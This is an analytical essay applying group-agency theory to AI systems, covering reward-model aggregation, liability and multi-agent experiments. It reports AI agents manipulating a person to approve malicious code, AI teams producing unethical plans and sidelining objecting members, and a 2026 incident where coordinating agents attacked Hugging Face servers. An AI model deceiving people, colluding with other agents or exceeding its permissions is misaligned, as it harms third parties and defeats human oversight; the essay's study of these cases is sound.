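Philosophers have begun to ask whether AI systems could be members of group agents, and how this would affect a group's obligations and responsibility. An Oxford workshop, the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, included these questions in its programme. Pettit requires a member to foresee that its work will help the group. A bank's credit-scoring program can't do this, so it is more like the bank's filing system than its clerks. An AI agent that plans its own work and keeps track of whom the work is for might qualify as a member. The theorem applies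 whether or not the system is a member, but List and Pettit's standard of incentive compatibility only makes sense for a participant with ends of its own.

In an organisation that mixes people and AI systems, as in an ordinary company, charters, posts that outlast their holders and the division of work can separate the organisation's goals from those of its people. Some of these effects may be stronger in the mixed organisation. A purchasing manager who hates the company's policy can argue, stall or resign. If a program does her job and follows the policy, the company can pursue a goal that hardly anyone would be willing to serve.

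Kuipers thinks a corporation has no conscience, because it can't feel shame or guilt, but he hopes it can learn to use the moral sense of the people in it. That is a reason to worry about replacing those people with machines, since each replacement leaves the corporation with less moral sense to use. Kuipers imagines an extreme case in which a corporation, perhaps in finance, has no human workers or even shareholders.

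Machines can also weaken the argument for dividing up the work. Asking three specialists instead of one helps only if they don't all make the same mistakes. If the company fills all three posts with copies of one program, and the copies make the same mistakes, their majority is right no more often than a single copy.

### Three raters and an inconsistent set of labels

Many developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare answers, a program called a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

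Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much of a certain medicine is dangerous, and a developer asks three raters how the chatbot should respond:

| | Is the user at risk? | If the user is at risk, should it decline? | Should it decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Rater 2 | yes | no | no |
| Rater 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each rater is consistent. Rater 2, for example, thinks people at risk most need a frank answer. But the majority labels imply both that the chatbot should decline and that it shouldn't.

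The theorem applies here if the developer records one yes or no for each question, gives every rater equal weight and treats every question in the same way. What the chatbot learns depends on how the developer uses the labels. If the developer trains it on all three majorities, it may learn to recognise the risk, state the rule and then break it. If the developer uses only the last column, which works like a conclusion-based procedure, the chatbot answers the question without learning any reasons. If the developer derives the last label from the other two, which is a premise-based procedure, the chatbot declines although two of the three raters think it should answer.

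The developer could also avoid the contradiction by training the system to predict what share of raters would say yes, as long as it doesn't treat every share above one half as a yes.

A committee that found this conflict could discuss it and vote again, but raters who work separately never learn that their majorities conflict, so someone else has to notice the problem.

*Are You the A-hole?* (Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The system extracts the points that commenters make, weights each one, and searches for the verdict that fits as much of the weighted total as possible without contradiction. Its verdicts differed from the most popular label 62% of the time, and independent human evaluators agreed with the system 86% of the time.

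This doesn't mean that 62% of the majorities were inconsistent. The system can disagree with a consistent majority because it weighs reasons instead of counting votes, and it may also misread some comments. Such a search also can't always settle a conflict. In the medicine example, each rater's answers agree with five of the nine labels in the table, and no consistent set of answers agrees with more, so the search would end in a three-way tie.

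### How reward models combine preferences

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, in which a rater says which of two answers is better. In the common Bradley–Terry model, each answer has a score, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are the answers' scores. Training finds the scores that make the raters' choices most probable.

Scores are numbers, so they always put the answers in a consistent order. Arrow's theorem implies that when there are three or more answers, a method that always does this must violate another of the theorem's conditions, and here that condition is independence. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) cites a proof that, if the model can give each answer any score, training ranks the answers by the Borda count. Under this voting rule, an answer gets a point each time a rater ranks it above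 another answer.

Suppose three of five raters rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. Then B gets seven points, A six and C two. The reward model therefore ranks B above A, although three of the five raters prefer A. Without C, A would have won. The model's ranking of A and B depends on where the raters place C, which is very close to what List and Pettit call holistic supervenience. The difference is that the model's ranking depends on the ratings it received, so it doesn't change if the raters later change their minds.

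Majority preferences can also form a cycle, as Condorcet found. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that a single score can't represent such preferences. If three answers form a perfectly symmetrical cycle, training gives them all the same score, as though the raters had no preference among them. Some researchers would instead have the system choose at random, with probabilities set so that no other answer could beat its choice on average. In the symmetrical cycle, it would give each answer a third of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that such methods make the aggregation rule more explicit, but that some of the theory connecting them to voting has appeared only in preprints.

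A reward model can even go against a unanimous preference. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* found that this can happen when the score has to be a weighted sum of an answer's features. It can't happen if each answer can be given any score.

For example, three of four raters like both detail and warmth in an answer, but care four times as much about detail as about warmth. The fourth dislikes both equally. When two answers differ only in detail, three of the four raters prefer the more detailed one. When they differ only in warmth, the same three prefer the warmer one. The reward model therefore learns to give both features the same weight, about 1.1 per unit.

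All four raters would prefer an answer with one extra unit of detail to one with three extra units of warmth. The first three value the detailed answer at 4 and the warm one at 3, and the fourth would rather put up with one unwanted unit than three. But the reward model scores the detailed answer at 1.1 and the warm one at 3.3. If the raters also compared these two answers directly, their agreement would help to correct the weights, but it might not be enough if there were far more comparisons of other answers.

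The result resembles the workers' case, where the company bought a guard that none of them wanted. But here the cause is a reward model too crude to represent what the raters care about. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that researchers have adapted a rule from voting theory to guarantee better behaviour in this setting.

A system that learns from people's comparisons can also recommend things that make them worse off overall. Imagine that six of ten people find a recipe slightly tastier with nuts, and the other four are allergic to them. If the system has no information about who is allergic and each person's choice counts once, it learns to recommend nuts. Most people prefer that, but following the advice would do much more harm than good. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites earlier work showing that hidden differences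 like this can produce results very different from those we would get by adding up benefits and harms.

Raters may also have different preferences from the people who will use the system. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) compare this kind of training with voting, and list the choice of raters and unrepresentative sets of questions among the training's known problems. According to the economics survey, if the raters are a narrow group of contractors, the system follows an implicit rule for combining their labels, rather than society's preferences. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues for using voting theory to choose that rule deliberately.

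*Hidden Consensus* (2026), a small study in Malaysia, suggests that a single training target can also hide agreement. Three of the study's 20 annotators reviewed the responses to each of 107 prompts, and they could accept more than one. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted more than one. Training on only the most popular response would discard that information. But the study did not ask logically linked questions, so it can't be used to estimate how often raters produce inconsistent majorities. Neither can the proofs, which show only that such majorities are possible.

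Some of the structural causes of divergence also apply to AI systems. A developer's written instructions to raters work rather like a charter, because a rater who is paid to follow them may approve an answer she would reject if she were free to judge for herself.

### Text by many authors

Chatbots also learn from huge amounts of text written by many more people. List and Pettit's theorem doesn't apply to this process, because these writers didn't answer a common set of questions, and no procedure combines a complete set of judgements from each of them into one set for the chatbot. The chatbot learns which words tend to follow which others, so it may sound like a doctor in one conversation and a conspiracy theorist in the next.

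The structural causes don't apply to the authors either. The authors have no posts in the system and get no rewards for serving its goals, and many died before anyone built it. The company that develops the chatbot does have purposes, which it tries to teach the chatbot after this stage.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, describe how an AI system gets its goals. After learning from text, it has no goal except perhaps predicting the next word. Its developers then reward it for following instructions and ethical guidelines, and for solving problems whose answers they can check. Later it receives instructions from the company and the user, and may have memories of earlier work. Arbel and his colleagues argue that its goals come from all of these together, and that no human fully controls or observes the result.

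They compare it to a puppy that learns not to urinate in the living room but thinks the bedroom is allowed. A system can likewise learn a different rule from the one its trainers had in mind. The closest corporate parallel is probably the call centre whose pay scheme produced short calls. We don't need inconsistent majorities to explain what went wrong in either case.

### Whether an AI system has views and choices of its own

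An AI system's views can differ from people's only if it has views. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) considers the objection that chatbots seem to lack stable beliefs, because they may contradict themselves when different people ask the same thing. He answers with the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's argument that an accurate picture of the world helps in predicting text, so training may produce internal states that work like beliefs even though nobody intended this. Levinstein and Herrmann think whether it does is largely an empirical question. List also cites researchers who found states inside language models that reliably track places and dates.

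He then says that to have free will, an AI system would have to be an agent with beliefs and goals, have more than one course of action open to it, and control its actions through those beliefs and goals. Control here means that the system wouldn't have acted as it did without a certain goal, and that with that goal it would have done the same in similar circumstances.

One objection is that a computer's circuits may allow only one outcome. List replies that this is true only at the level of the circuits. If we describe the system by its beliefs and goals instead of the exact state of its circuits, the description may allow several actions. He thinks companies can have free will in the same sense.

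But List doesn't think a chess computer has free will, because we can explain its moves equally well with a fixed function from each position to the next. He would credit a system with choices only if doing so explained its behaviour clearly better than a mechanical description does. This test seems stricter than the 2011 book's definition of agency, which counts the robot that sets bottles upright as an agent even though we can explain its behaviour perfectly well by its receptors and wheels.

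List doesn't claim that any present AI system has free will. He thinks moral responsibility requires both free will and the ability to make moral judgements.

In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) accepts that a chatbot may count as an agent on List and Pettit's definition. Its internal numbers represent the world, its training and the user's request give it goals, and it acts by producing text. But Dai argues that such systems don't meet the book's conditions for responsibility. A system may represent one action as morally better than another and still be unable to take it. Dai proposes treating AI as the outcome of a political process in which people with conflicting aims compete. This fits the raters better than List's comparison with parents, because it raises the questions of who chose them and whose ratings counted.

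### Licensing autonomous systems

AI systems may leave responsibility gaps much as companies do. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, mentions a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an unreleased Anthropic model created fake identities and tried to manipulate a person into approving malicious code. Fourie treats this as anecdotal evidence that AI systems can pursue goals that nobody programmed into them. If a system did this outside a test and caused harm, its developers and operators might all be able to show that they had taken reasonable care.

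List would extend his licensing proposal for companies to autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings, such as medicine, finance and war. Regulators would allow these systems only if either the systems are fit to be held responsible or somebody else takes full responsibility for what they do. He wants to stop people from avoiding blame by saying "the algorithm did it".

He describes two ways to make a system capable of moral judgement. Engineers can write moral rules into it, which makes the system easier to check in advance, but morality is extremely difficult to put into exact rules. Or they can train it on a large collection of moral decisions, which may capture human judgement better but makes the system harder to check. If those decisions come from many people, this approach faces the same problems as the ratings. List also mentions a proposal for a recorder, like an aircraft's, that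 would let investigators reconstruct a system's decisions after an accident.

Where no system can meet the standard, he suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for any harm even if nobody was at fault. The food industry already has such rules.

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply published in the same journal, argues that this requirement is too strict. An AI system might diagnose patients more accurately than doctors without being able to reason about right and wrong. Banning it could lead to more deaths, and regulators can instead test it and withdraw it if it proves dangerous.

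The reply also objects to transferring responsibility. List's gaps arise because nobody is fully responsible, so a law that makes someone fully liable assigns that person more responsibility than they deserve. List himself says that we shouldn't blame something just to fill a gap. Directors help compose their company rather than just causing it to exist, and they have some control over it and have agreed to answer for it. An AI system that keeps learning after its sale may have nobody in that position, because its programmers lose contact with it and the hospital that bought it can't follow every change. The reply argues that making the manufacturer pay would be ordinary corporate responsibility rather than anything special to AI.

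As an alternative, the reply suggests no-fault insurance for medical AI, which would pay patients without blaming anyone. This may suit hospitals, but it gives developers little reason to improve their systems unless the premiums rise with the harm those systems cause. List could also answer that liability need not be a form of blame. A company that profits from selling a risky product can reasonably be made to pay for the damage, even if it took every precaution.

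Fourie thinks accounts like List's concentrate too much on moral agency, because an action can have legal consequences even if whatever performed it can't make moral judgements. One of List's referees similarly suggested that the law could hold an owner liable when an AI system acts unreasonably on the owner's behalf, much as it holds employers liable for their employees.

### Companies run by AI agents

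In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended exploring whether to give the most sophisticated robots legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey objected that manufacturers were trying to escape responsibility. List thinks giving an AI system legal personhood wouldn't excuse the people behind it any more than a company's legal personhood excuses its directors.

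Arbel and his colleagues propose something closer to an ordinary company. They begin with the problem of identifying which AI system did something. In their example, you let an AI assistant speed up your home internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' systems and work alongside a group of smaller agents. Three months later, the FBI asks why your house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say how many separate agents were involved, let alone which was to blame.

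The law would first have to connect each AI agent's action to a person, which Arbel and his colleagues call thin identity. They think the law also needs thick identity, the ability to pick out lasting AI agents with coherent goals of their own. People can't watch everything their AI agents do, so punishing only the people would be like punishing only Wal-Mart when one of its employees commits mass murder.

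Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court. It could act only by using a secure digital certificate. Its owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited powers to other agents. This would connect each action to a human owner. Delaware law, by contrast, requires a company's directors to be human.

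Thick identity is supposed to develop by itself. AI agents need money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, and the A-corp would own both. Its managers would therefore avoid sharing control with agents that might spend its resources on other goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money and disappear. The survivors would have coherent goals and something to lose, so the threat of damages would deter them.

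This repeats Kuipers's argument from selection and has the same weakness. Selection favours companies that keep their resources, but a company may keep them by harming people without getting caught. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki wanted to ban businesses run by algorithms because he thought they would be useful mostly for crime. Arbel and his colleagues reply that governments could require A-corps to follow the rules in exchange for access to American markets and computing power.

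An A-corp would be a group agent whose working members were machines, and its goals could diverge from those of both its workers and its owners. Arbel and his colleagues expect its goals generally to match those of its senior AI managers, while the agents below them may want something else. A human owner might therefore have to fund a goal he doesn't share. Common goals wouldn't keep an A-corp's judgements consistent either. Agents with the same goals can still disagree about the facts, and if they vote on connected questions, their majority judgements can conflict, as the judges' did.

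## Tests and formal models of groups of AI agents

An A-corp is still a proposal, but teams of AI agents already write software, do research and answer customers. These teams are easier to study than companies because a researcher can repeatedly give the same job to a team and to a single agent and compare the results.

### A consultancy and a software team

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared AI organisations with individual agents on 12 tasks. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They define an "AI organisation" as a group of AI agents that have different roles, communicate, and work towards a common goal. In their main experiments, every agent is the same language model with a different prompt. Anthropic trains Claude to follow its constitution, a published standard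 of behaviour, so one might expect a group of Claudes to catch one another's lapses.

Ten of the tasks went to a consultancy, where managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and a communication director wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based each task on conduct that a US federal agency had acted against, such as discriminatory lending. One task, about a car plant, drew on the Volkswagen case. The single agent received the same request and a list of the consultancy's roles, and had to imagine a discussion among the consultants before writing its proposal.

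Seven language models gave the proposals two grades from 1 to 7, one for business value and one for ethics. For the ethics grade, they used questions adapted from Claude's constitution about matters such as discrimination and privacy.

A software team, in which a project manager divides up the work and coders approve one another's code, did the other two tasks. In one, the team builds a program that picks 50 news articles to attract as many views as possible, from a collection in which false stories tend to attract more. In the other, it builds a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers didn't need a grader for these tasks because they could run each program and count the views and false stories, or the costs and missed cases.

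### The gap in ethics scores

In one consultancy task, a bank wants 25% more profit from consumer loans and mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and members of certain minorities, who refinance their loans or pay late fees. In one run, a single agent using Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target these people and suggested clearer fees and financial education instead. An organisation of agents using the same model proposed seeking customers in postcodes with household incomes below $45,000, offering them automatic refinancing, and preparing documents to defend the plan to regulators. The single agent scored 2 for business and 7 for ethics, while the organisation scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

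Across all ten consultancy tasks, single agents using Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than organisations did. Part of this gap comes from refusals, which earn almost full marks for ethics and are more common among single agents. In an organisation, agents who are willing to continue stop emailing those who refuse. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points, about 78% of the original. The gap also appeared within individual tasks, which suggests that it did not arise only because the remaining proposals came from milder tasks. For a plan to sell painkillers, for example, single agents averaged 5.16 and organisations 3.42.

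Language models might also give high marks to cautious wording. To check this, the researchers asked people to rate 74 of the proposals without telling them whether a single agent or an organisation had written each one. The raters had to judge what would happen if the proposal were carried out, so a reassuring disclaimer did not count in its favour. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and organisations 0.38, while the language models had given the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. The gap was slightly smaller with human raters, but still large. Only one person rated each proposal, so we can't tell how often two people would have agreed.

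The organisations' higher business scores are harder to interpret. Graders had to check whether a proposal had replaced the client's problem with an easier, more generic or more ethical one, so an agent that offered the bank an ethical alternative was likely to lose business marks. On the software tasks, which don't have this weakness, the teams also did better on the business goal and worse on ethics.

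### How the ethical limits got lost

After reading the agents' messages and code, Shen and colleagues proposed two mechanisms.

The first is the division of tasks, which has a similar effect in human firms. Agents with broad roles in the consultancy raised ethical concerns, but those that only searched the web or projected revenues did their part without considering the whole plan. A single agent always had access to the whole plan. In the news task, single agents usually combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, but teams almost always left the safeguards out.

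The second is poor coordination. Agents busy with their own work ignored emails from colleagues who objected, then dropped those colleagues from later emails. Other agents, trying to be helpful, added a caveat to a harmful suggestion instead of rejecting it. Townsend Thoresen's managers also failed to act on their captains' complaints, but they kept inviting the captains to meetings.

In one run of the news task, a team badly lost track of its aim. The team wrote in its documentation that the program should minimise misinformation, but the program's code ranked articles higher if they seemed more likely to be false. Of the 50 articles the team's program chose, 88% were false, compared with 20% of those chosen by a single agent's program. Both were well above the 5% limit in the instructions. The team's program attracted 4.1 million views and the single agent's 2.7 million.

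The researchers say that one agent wrote the documentation and another wrote the ranking code. The code calls its result a "priority score", a name that would make sense in a program that picks out suspicious articles for someone to check, so the second agent may have misunderstood what the ranking was for. If so, the team made a mistake much like that of the toy company whose departments each trimmed the safety margin, and we needn't suppose that the team had adopted spreading false news as a goal.

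Both mechanisms are plausible, but reading transcripts can't show how much each contributes. A direct test would change one thing, for example by preventing agents from dropping a colleague from their emails, and measure whether the gap shrinks.

Shen and colleagues also report that simple remedies based on review don't close the gap, but they don't describe the experiments behind this claim. They leave other remedies, such as agents that monitor the rest, for future work. The software team is better evidence for the claim because its process included review. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. In one case, a coder that had written a fairly balanced ranking method approved a colleague's strategy that maximised misinformation.

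Reorganising the consultancy didn't help much either. The researchers tried 90 versions that differed in size, hierarchy and who could email whom, and most of these features had little effect. The ethics scores depended much more on how many agents had prompts telling them to ignore ethics.

### Which models showed the gap

The result depends heavily on the model. The researchers repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had tested specifically for safety when acting as an agent. The table shows how far organisations fell below single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1:

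| | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The gap between single agents and teams almost disappeared in the consultancy and the sepsis task. It stayed the same in the news task, where the newer model made both more careful by the same amount. Even in the consultancy, organisations using Opus 4.5 occasionally produced very unethical proposals for the car plant and for an election campaign.

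Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps about as large as those of Opus 4.1. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed no general gap, because its single agents also scored low on ethics. With GPT-5-mini, single agents were often better at the business task, since agents in the organisations kept failing to send emails or format them correctly. The researchers also graded the OpenAI models against OpenAI's published standard and found a difference in only some tasks. The gap seems to appear only when a model behaves well alone and is capable enough to work in a team.

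The abstract for an earlier workshop version, *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, stated the result without qualification. The later title changes "are" to "can be", which fits the evidence better. The newest Claude model in the study, Opus 4.5, dates from November 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to how groups of newer models behave.

### Did the consultancy want anything?

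The consultancy pursued profit because the client asked it to. The experiment shows that a group can depart from standards its members were trained to follow, but not that the group formed a goal of its own. To test for that, the researchers could have changed the request halfway through. If the client had said it no longer cared about profit and the agents had kept looking for profitable borrowers, there would have been some reason to say that the goal now belonged to the consultancy.

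The experiment also doesn't measure a divergence of judgement in List and Pettit's sense. The single agent is the same model as the consultancy's members, but it isn't one of them, and it saw the whole problem while many of them worked on a fragment. Nobody asked the web-search intern or the financial analyst whether they approved of the finished proposal. If most of the members had rejected it, the consultancy would have been like the workers' company that bought the safety guard. If they had all approved of it, working in a group would have changed the members' own judgements, which would then not diverge from the group's.

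In their summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Shen, Zhu and colleagues draw a more practical conclusion from the study, that safety tests on single agents don't show that a group is safe. This follows even if the group has no goals, because a bank that bought the consultancy's plan would still harm the same borrowers.

### Rules that help a group use what it knows

The software team's reviewers mostly failed, but other kinds of review may still work. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) tested when a group of AI agents gains more from better rules than from a more capable model.

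In one experiment, the agents have to find the right answer among 12 options. There are 16 clue cards, each of which states one fact, for example that the answer is neither K nor E. Worker agents copy their cards into records, a program checks each record against the card, and a final agent sees all the correct records in one table. The results depend on how Han deals the cards:

| | Decisive clues that reach the table | Correct answers |
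|---|---|---|
| 3 workers, 2 cards each | 36% | 26% |
| 3 workers, 4 cards each | 76% | 96% |
| 4 workers, 4 different cards each | 100% | 100% |

With the last arrangement, a small model was right every time. A model almost nine times as large had the same cards and made the same number of calls, but without the shared table it was right about 42% of the time because it couldn't use clues that never reached it.

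In another experiment, several reports repeated the same wrong clue. Voting and debate kept the error because they treated repetition as independent support. When a program instead checked each report against its source, the small model's accuracy was 68 percentage points higher than the large model's. Checking only the reports' format was much less effective. This may be why the software team's reviewers achieved so little by running tests not designed to catch misinformation.

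These rules help meet List and Pettit's standard of good information. Han also simulated agents with a reason to lie, which is a matter of incentive compatibility. Even severe penalties discouraged lying only if an inspector could tell which reports were false.

Han also found that rules lose their advantage when a more capable model can do the same work directly, or when the group can't act reliably on the information the rules produce. The puzzles also have right answers that a program can check, whereas an agent's objection that a loan is predatory is harder to verify. A consultancy could pass every objection on to the director and still need somebody to judge whether each one is sound.

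### Predicting many agents as one

None of these experiments establishes whether a group of AI agents is itself an agent. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a mathematical criterion for this in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. Roughly, a group is a collective agent if a model that replaces it with a single rational agent still correctly predicts what happens, including what would happen if circumstances changed.

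Applying the criterion takes several steps:

1. Build a detailed model that contains every agent, what each wants, and how their choices affect the world.
2. Build a simpler model in which one agent with one goal stands in for the group.
3. Specify how events and changes in the detailed model translate into the simpler one.
4. Make a change in the detailed model, work out the result, and translate it. Then translate the change itself and work out what the single agent would do.

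If the two results match for every change under consideration, the simpler model is valid. "Rational" here usually means that an agent makes the best response, the choice that gets it the most of what it wants given how everything else behaves. Any behaviour would count as rational for an agent that doesn't care what happens, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its way of choosing changes in at least some circumstances.

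The main example is a common design for programs that learn by trial and error. It has two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its only aim is to predict accurately. The actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward, so neither part aims at the reward itself.

Suppose the program sends a delivery van by the coast road or the hill road, and the reward is an on-time delivery. The coast road is clear 30% of the time and the hill road 80%. The van arrives on time 90% of the time if its road is clear, and 20% of the time if it is jammed. An accurate critic makes these predictions:

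- Coast road: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41
- Hill road: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

The actor picks the hill road. If roadworks leave the hill road clear only 10% of the time, the critic's prediction for it falls to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27, and the actor switches to the coast road. A single agent that wanted punctual deliveries would make the same two choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the pair's choices match such an agent's whatever the probabilities are, so the actor and critic together are a collective agent whose goal is the reward.

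An existing method for finding an agent's incentives implies that neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to influence the conditions that lead to a reward, although the whole program clearly does. This incentive appears only when we treat the two parts as one agent.

The pair pursues something that neither part pursues, so this is a real divergence of goals. It can be explained by the fact that engineers design such programs to seek reward. The proof also assumes that the critic predicts perfectly, and it doesn't cover changes to the critic. If somebody altered the critic so that it overrated the coast road, the van would take that road and the single-agent model couldn't explain why.

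Sharing a goal doesn't make two agents into one. Suppose two agents each score 2 points if both choose B, 1 point if both choose A, and nothing if they choose differently. If each expects the other to choose A, neither gains by switching alone, so they may both keep choosing A. A single agent choosing for both would always pick B. The pair therefore fails the test if each agent makes its best response to the choice it expects from the other, but passes if each chooses assuming the other will adapt.

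### What the criterion rules out, and what it measures

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold. The first is that each part of the group follows a fixed rule, which stays the same even if the other parts' rules or the consequences of its actions change. The second is that the simpler model keeps all the information on which the group's decision depends. For example, three programs that approve loans by fixed formulas will go on using those formulas even if every borrower stops repaying, so together they don't form an agent that seeks repayment.

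The researchers hope that results like this could help with safety methods that rely on AI agents opposing each other. In one such method, two agents argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. The method could fail if the two secretly worked together, so a proof that they don't form a collective agent would be reassuring. This first theorem is of limited help, though, because it doesn't cover agents that adapt to one another, which are the most likely to collude.

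The criterion can also come in degrees. The authors simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, each of whom preferred a certain level of pollution given what the other countries did. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tested how well they could predict each country's pollution by treating the country as one agent. For comparison, they also measured the error from predicting that the changes would have no effect. The table shows the average error, added up over the five countries:

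| How the country decides | Treating it as one agent | Assuming no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method uses payments to give citizens a reason to be honest, then picks the level with the greatest total benefit to them. In this simulation, that total has the same mathematical form as one citizen's preferences, so the method was certain to do well. Median voting wasn't guaranteed to do well, but treating the country as one agent still removed about 89% of the error.

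Under the random dictator, each country draws a citizen by lot and follows that person's preferences. Predictions that treat the country as one agent are then slightly less accurate than assuming that the changes do nothing. Some of that error comes from the random draw, and no single prediction could avoid it. The problem is the lottery rather than dictatorship itself, because a country with one permanent dictator would behave exactly like an agent with that person's goals.

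The simulated citizens are simple equations, not AI agents. They vote on a single number, and each citizen likes a value less the further it is from their favourite, so majority votes are always consistent. Because the citizens vote on only one question, the simulation leaves out the connected questions that cause the discursive dilemma.

### How the criterion differs from List and Pettit's

Jørgensen and colleagues look at a group's behaviour from outside, so their approach is closer to Dennett's interpretivism than to List's realism. Even a company whose owner secretly makes every decision would pass their test.

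The two approaches can also classify very simple machines differently. If somebody rewired List and Pettit's robot so that its levers knocked bottles over instead of lifting them, it would presumably behave the same way. It would then seem to be an agent on List and Pettit's account but not a non-trivial agent on the new criterion, which requires a policy that changes when its consequences do.

Pettit and Jørgensen and colleagues would probably also disagree about markets. Pettit denies that wheat traders form an agent, but Jørgensen and colleagues include a market of buyers and sellers among the groups we might intuitively treat as an agent even though their members have different objectives. On their criterion, a market would qualify if it always responded to change as a single agent seeking the greatest total gain from trade would, even if it had no common plan and nobody spoke for it.

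The new criterion is more precise than Pettit's question about what a group would do if circumstances changed, and it requires much the same evidence. But before we can do the mathematics, we have to choose which changes to consider, how to translate between the models, and what to count as rational, and the answer depends on these choices.

### Emergent goals

Lewis Hammond, who helped develop the criterion, also led *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a broad survey of the dangers of interacting AI agents. It lists "emergent agency" among seven factors that can make such groups dangerous. They use the term to mean that harmless systems may together acquire new capabilities or goals, including goals "that cannot be ascribed to any individual".

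Emergent capabilities are much easier to accept than emergent goals. Four people can lift a piano that none of them could lift alone, but we wouldn't infer from this that they form a group with its own purpose. The actor and critic show that an emergent goal is possible, but their system was built to have one, and a goal that nobody intended would be more worrying.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that recent events have already confirmed the survey's warnings. It stresses that a group may lack safety properties that all its members have, such as accepting human correction, and may have dangerous capabilities that none of them has. The Claude consultancy supports the claim about safety properties. Both claims could be true of a group that has no goal.

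### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to work separately in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI began to use a shared message board. *The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) discusses what kind of group they formed, and draws on an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

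The agents were better organised than the bathers who formed a chain to save a child. They developed signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, and rules about who owned which resource. Some became coordinators and assigned work, which other agents often delegated further. One early organiser handed over its files to a successor, which carried on the work. Projects and conventions could therefore outlast the agents that started them, as a company's posts outlast the people who hold them.

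Some agents also took risks for the group. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that might end their own runs. One agent agreed, writing in its reasoning, "We should obey collective", but then asked for a delay. Another agent reminded it of its commitment, and it decided to go ahead. Grinbaum warns that such written reasoning may not reveal what caused an agent's behaviour. But the agents appealed to the group's expectations when they decided what to do, and some took concerns to the board instead of to a human.

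He calls the resulting order "the Board" and describes it as "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". Agents created its rules together, and the rules then constrained them as if from outside. That isn't enough to make the Board an agent, since a queue also constrains the people who form it. The Board had no stable membership, no unified way of making decisions, and no way for anyone to hold it responsible.

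The evidence that the Board met List and Pettit's three conditions is mixed. The shared files could serve as representations, but the Board apparently had no settled way to choose between conflicting files. It had projects that many agents served, yet some agents disobeyed its instructions, and roughly 500 of the 1,200 didn't join the attack. It could act through the agents that followed its instructions, but Pettit would also ask what it would have done if the situation had changed. The STOP signals and the coordinators suggest that parts of the group could adapt, but they don't show that the whole group had a plan for making plans.

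One of those parts may have come closer to being a group agent, like the separate agents that Strudler thinks a large firm may contain. A coordinator and the agents that regularly accepted its assignments might have had common aims and a settled way of revising them, even if the Board as a whole didn't. Grinbaum notes that one of the most prominent coordinators wasn't the main coordinator of the attack, so we can't treat a single leader's aims as the Board's.

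It is also unclear whether the group's goals differed from its members'. Unlike the consultancy's agents, these agents had not been told to work as a team, and an agent that risked its own run for the others put the common project ahead of its assigned task. Grinbaum takes this as a sign that a group's internal dynamics can change its agents' goals. But if the agents had similar assignments, the common project may have been just a means to what each was already trying to do.

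The logs are far more detailed than any company's minutes, but they record only one course of events. Pettit's test and the causal criterion both depend on what the group would have done under other circumstances. Researchers could investigate this by running similar agents again in a safely isolated copy of the environment, with different assignments or without some of the coordinators, and seeing which projects continued.
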